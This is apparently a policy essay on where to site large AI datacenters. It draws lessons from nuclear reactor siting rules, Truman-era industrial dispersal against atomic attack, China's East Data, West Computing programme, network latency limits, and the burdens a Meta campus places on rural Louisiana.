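Reactor siting has always involved a trade-off between distance and engineering. In an early text of the rule, the NRC's predecessor expected that experience with working plants would give a better basis for comparing engineered safeguards with isolation. The proposal the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July gives more weight to engineering and flexibility. It would keep the preference for less populated areas but allow reactors in denser ones if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at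 the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

A similar exception for datacenters would let a city keep a small one that its hospitals need nearby. It would also let developers argue that almost any project is worth the risk, especially if they write the assessment themselves.

### Spreading factories beyond one bomb

American planners learned the value of dispersal by bombing Germany. In August 1943, American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, where factories made about 52 percent of Germany's ball bearings. The Germans began moving production elsewhere, and by the following August they had moved half of the Schweinfurt factory. They later boasted that no equipment had been held up for lack of bearings. German aircraft factories, split among hundreds of sites, produced more airframes in 1944 despite the bombing. *War against the Center*, Galison's history of these ideas, describes how the Americans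 who studied the damage began to see their own cities as targets.

The same analysts found that Germany couldn't disperse its power stations and had great difficulty repairing them. An AI campus resembles both the factories and the power stations. Its owner can divide the chips among many buildings, as the Germans divided their factories, but the chips still need gigawatts of power, and ten datacenters are not well dispersed if they all depend on one power station.

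The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. Truman (1951) responded in *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* with a policy of dispersing new and expanding industries. He did not apply it to existing factories because he feared that breaking up efficient industrial centres would make "the remedy become worse than the ill". New sites could be near the old industrial districts, within the same local market, so companies would not have to move to another part of the country.

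The government advised building factories 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or highly industrialised area. It also wanted them the same distance from major military installations, the opposite of what the Army now offers datacenter developers. Sites were supposed to have more than one transport link and, if possible, alternative sources of power. They also had to stay small enough not to become new targets.

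To find out where they could build, local planners had to map their own region as a bomber would:

1. Mark the important factories and the number of people who work in them.
2. Move a four-mile circle, representing the area one atomic bomb would destroy, over the map to find places with at least 16,000 of these workers.
3. Use the same circle to find places with at least 200,000 residents.
4. Join these places into one target zone and draw a line ten miles outside it.
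5. Put new defence factories beyond the line, without crowding them into another target.

A company that complied could get defence contracts, emergency loans, scarce building materials and a "certificate of necessity", which let it deduct the cost of a factory from its taxable profits over five years. On a $10 million factory, it could deduct $2 million a year, compared with $500,000 a year if the cost were spread over 20 years. The total deduction was the same, but the company got the tax savings much sooner.

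Truman issued an order because Congress had just refused to act. Time's *Spread Out* reported that a coalition from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes had defeated an Alabama congressman's attempt to push new defence plants into less populated inland areas. There was an outcry in Congress when Truman announced his own plan, and he replied that the programme moved no existing factory and only encouraged companies to space new ones a few miles apart, according to the Truman Library's *President's News Conference*.

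### What the policy achieved, and why it faded

Galison reports that by mid-June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief under the programme. Federal officials had also approved about 58 local surveys, though the guidance especially targeted the 168 largest metropolitan areas. The $30 billion shows that companies wanted the tax break, but the total doesn't measure how many factories the policy moved, because industry was already leaving crowded city centres for cheaper land and better road access. Galison thinks fear of the bomb strengthened this trend and made it respectable, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

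Planners in Milwaukee wanted to go further, and a 1954 report proposed banning new buildings in the centre of a target city unless they replaced old ones. Forbidding companies to build was much harder than paying them to build elsewhere, and the report predicted that some of its proposals would have to go to the Supreme Court.

Larger bombs then undermined the standard. The distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a hydrogen bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima does similar damage ten times as far away. A circle of damage four miles across grows to forty miles across, which puts a factory 20 miles from the centre at its edge. The chairman of a large steel company warned that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three quarters of American steelmaking. An advisory council of steelmakers wanted to disperse a quarter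 of the industry's capacity, at a cost of about $10 billion.

The tax incentive was shrinking too. During the Korean War, companies could apply under more than 200 targets for expanding particular industries, but only nine remained open by 1957, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Rapid Amortization of Emergency Facilities* (1957). The Treasury wanted to limit the tax break strictly to defence because it cost a great deal of revenue and gave some companies an unfair advantage. These objections were to the tax break in general, but without it the government had less to offer companies to build in dispersed locations. It was eventually acknowledged at a congressional hearing on civil defence that "there is no active program of dispersion", as quoted by the bookseller Ptak (2015).

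A government could use similar incentives for datacenters. Many American states already give them tax breaks and could make those depend on distance from homes. A utility could give priority to campuses in suitable places. AI capacity is growing so fast that these conditions would soon cover most of the computing, even if they applied only to new campuses.

The 1951 distances would be a poor guide for datacenters, though. They protected a factory from a bomb aimed at the city or at another factory, but a drone sent to destroy a datacenter would be aimed at the datacenter itself, so moving it 20 miles out of town would not protect it. Only a much longer move, like the one beyond the Urals that a Russian minister has called for, might put it out of range.

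### China's "East Data, West Computing"

China's programme has more to do with electricity and regional development than with war. The country's crowded eastern cities produce most of the demand for computing, while the west has more land and more spare wind, solar and hydroelectric power. In February 2022 the government finished approving eight national computing hubs, containing ten planned clusters of datacenters. Four hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The other four serve the Beijing, Shanghai, Pearl River Delta and Chengdu-Chongqing areas.

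Under the plan, eastern hubs handle work that needs a quick response, while western hubs handle jobs that can wait, such as storage, backup and large calculations. This is a form of workload separation, but the government sorts the work by how quickly it needs a response, not by how dangerous its loss would be, so a hospital's backup records and a large training run could easily end up in the same western cluster.

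In December 2023 the government set targets for the end of 2025. The hub regions were to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity, and parts of the network were to achieve delays of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between hubs. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond, so an extra 1,000 km of cable adds 5 milliseconds each way. A 20-millisecond limit allows at most 4,000 km of cable if it applies one way, or 2,000 km if it covers the round trip. The practical distances are shorter because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

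| Task | Effect of 1,000 km more cable | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on one campus | Almost none, because the chips exchange data locally | No |
| A chatbot answer that takes 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds, or 0.1 percent | No |
| An AI agent that calls a distant model 200 times in a row | 2 seconds | Rarely |
| A web page that needs 50 database lookups in a row over the long link | 0.5 seconds | Yes, unless the database moves too |
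| Keeping two copies of a bank account identical at every moment | At most about 100 changes a second to the same record, if each waits for the distant copy | Yes, for busy records |
| High-speed share trading, some games and machine control | 10 milliseconds on every reaction | Yes |

Most AI work is in the first three rows. The bank account example is a better reason to keep some ordinary cloud computing near its users. A company can avoid the wait by letting the distant copy fall a second or two behind, but it may lose that last second or two of records if the main site is destroyed.

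Many of China's datacenters have been underused. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that use was about 20 to 30 percent of capacity, after local governments had built far more than customers needed. Distance was only part of the problem, since customers also had trouble combining different makes of chip. If most of a datacenter's cost is in the building and hardware, each useful calculation costs roughly three times as much at 25 percent use as at 75 percent. A government that orders computing into remote areas risks these higher costs if customers don't follow.

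The programme offers limited evidence about safety. Moving computing from Shanghai to Inner Mongolia puts fewer people near it, but concentrating most new capacity in eight regions also makes targets easier for an attacker to identify. If the purpose were protection, planners would probably choose more and smaller clusters, as the UAE has reportedly considered.

### Who bears the cost of distance

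Engineers must extend power lines, water pipes and fibre cables to a remote campus, preferably along more than one route. The operator has to persuade specialists to move there or wait for them to travel when something breaks. The battery fire in Daejeon kept a big city's fire service busy for most of a day, and volunteer firefighters in a farming county would struggle to keep that up. The nearest burns unit could be hours away. A government could make the operator pay for a permanent fire crew on site, as large airports and chemical plants often have. This would add very little to the cost of a multibillion-dollar campus.

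People near a datacenter live with the turbines, the construction traffic and any danger, while most of its users live elsewhere. Meta is building one of its largest AI datacenters on former farmland in Richland Parish, a rural area of about 20,000 people in northeastern Louisiana. The local utility, Entergy, planned three gas-fired power plants for it with a combined capacity of about 2,260 MW, and state regulators approved them four to one in August 2025.

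State leaders supported the project for its investment, tax revenue and jobs. Meta promised about 500 permanent jobs in a poor area. Entergy said Meta's payments would help cover the cost of running the grid for everyone. Opponents, including the Louisiana consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that Meta's contract ran for only 15 years, about half the life of a gas plant, so other customers might have to pay for the rest. Those customers would also share the cost of a new transmission line, estimated at $550 million.

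The investment is large for such a small place, and many residents may reasonably prefer it to nothing. But the benefits depend on the company's future plans, and a small county isn't in a strong position to demand guarantees from one of the world's richest companies. A national rule that pushed datacenters out of cities would send more projects to places like this and give developers a reason to tell residents that the campus has to go somewhere.

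The dose limit in the reactor rules may be a fairer model for datacenters than the requirement to stay away from centres of 25,000 people. The distance requirement protects large populations but gives no extra protection to a village of 500, while the dose limit protects each person at the edge of the zone, however few neighbours they have. An exposure limit for datacenters would give a farmhouse the same protection from smoke as a block of flats. A rule that only measured the distance to the nearest city would let a developer build right beside the farmhouse.
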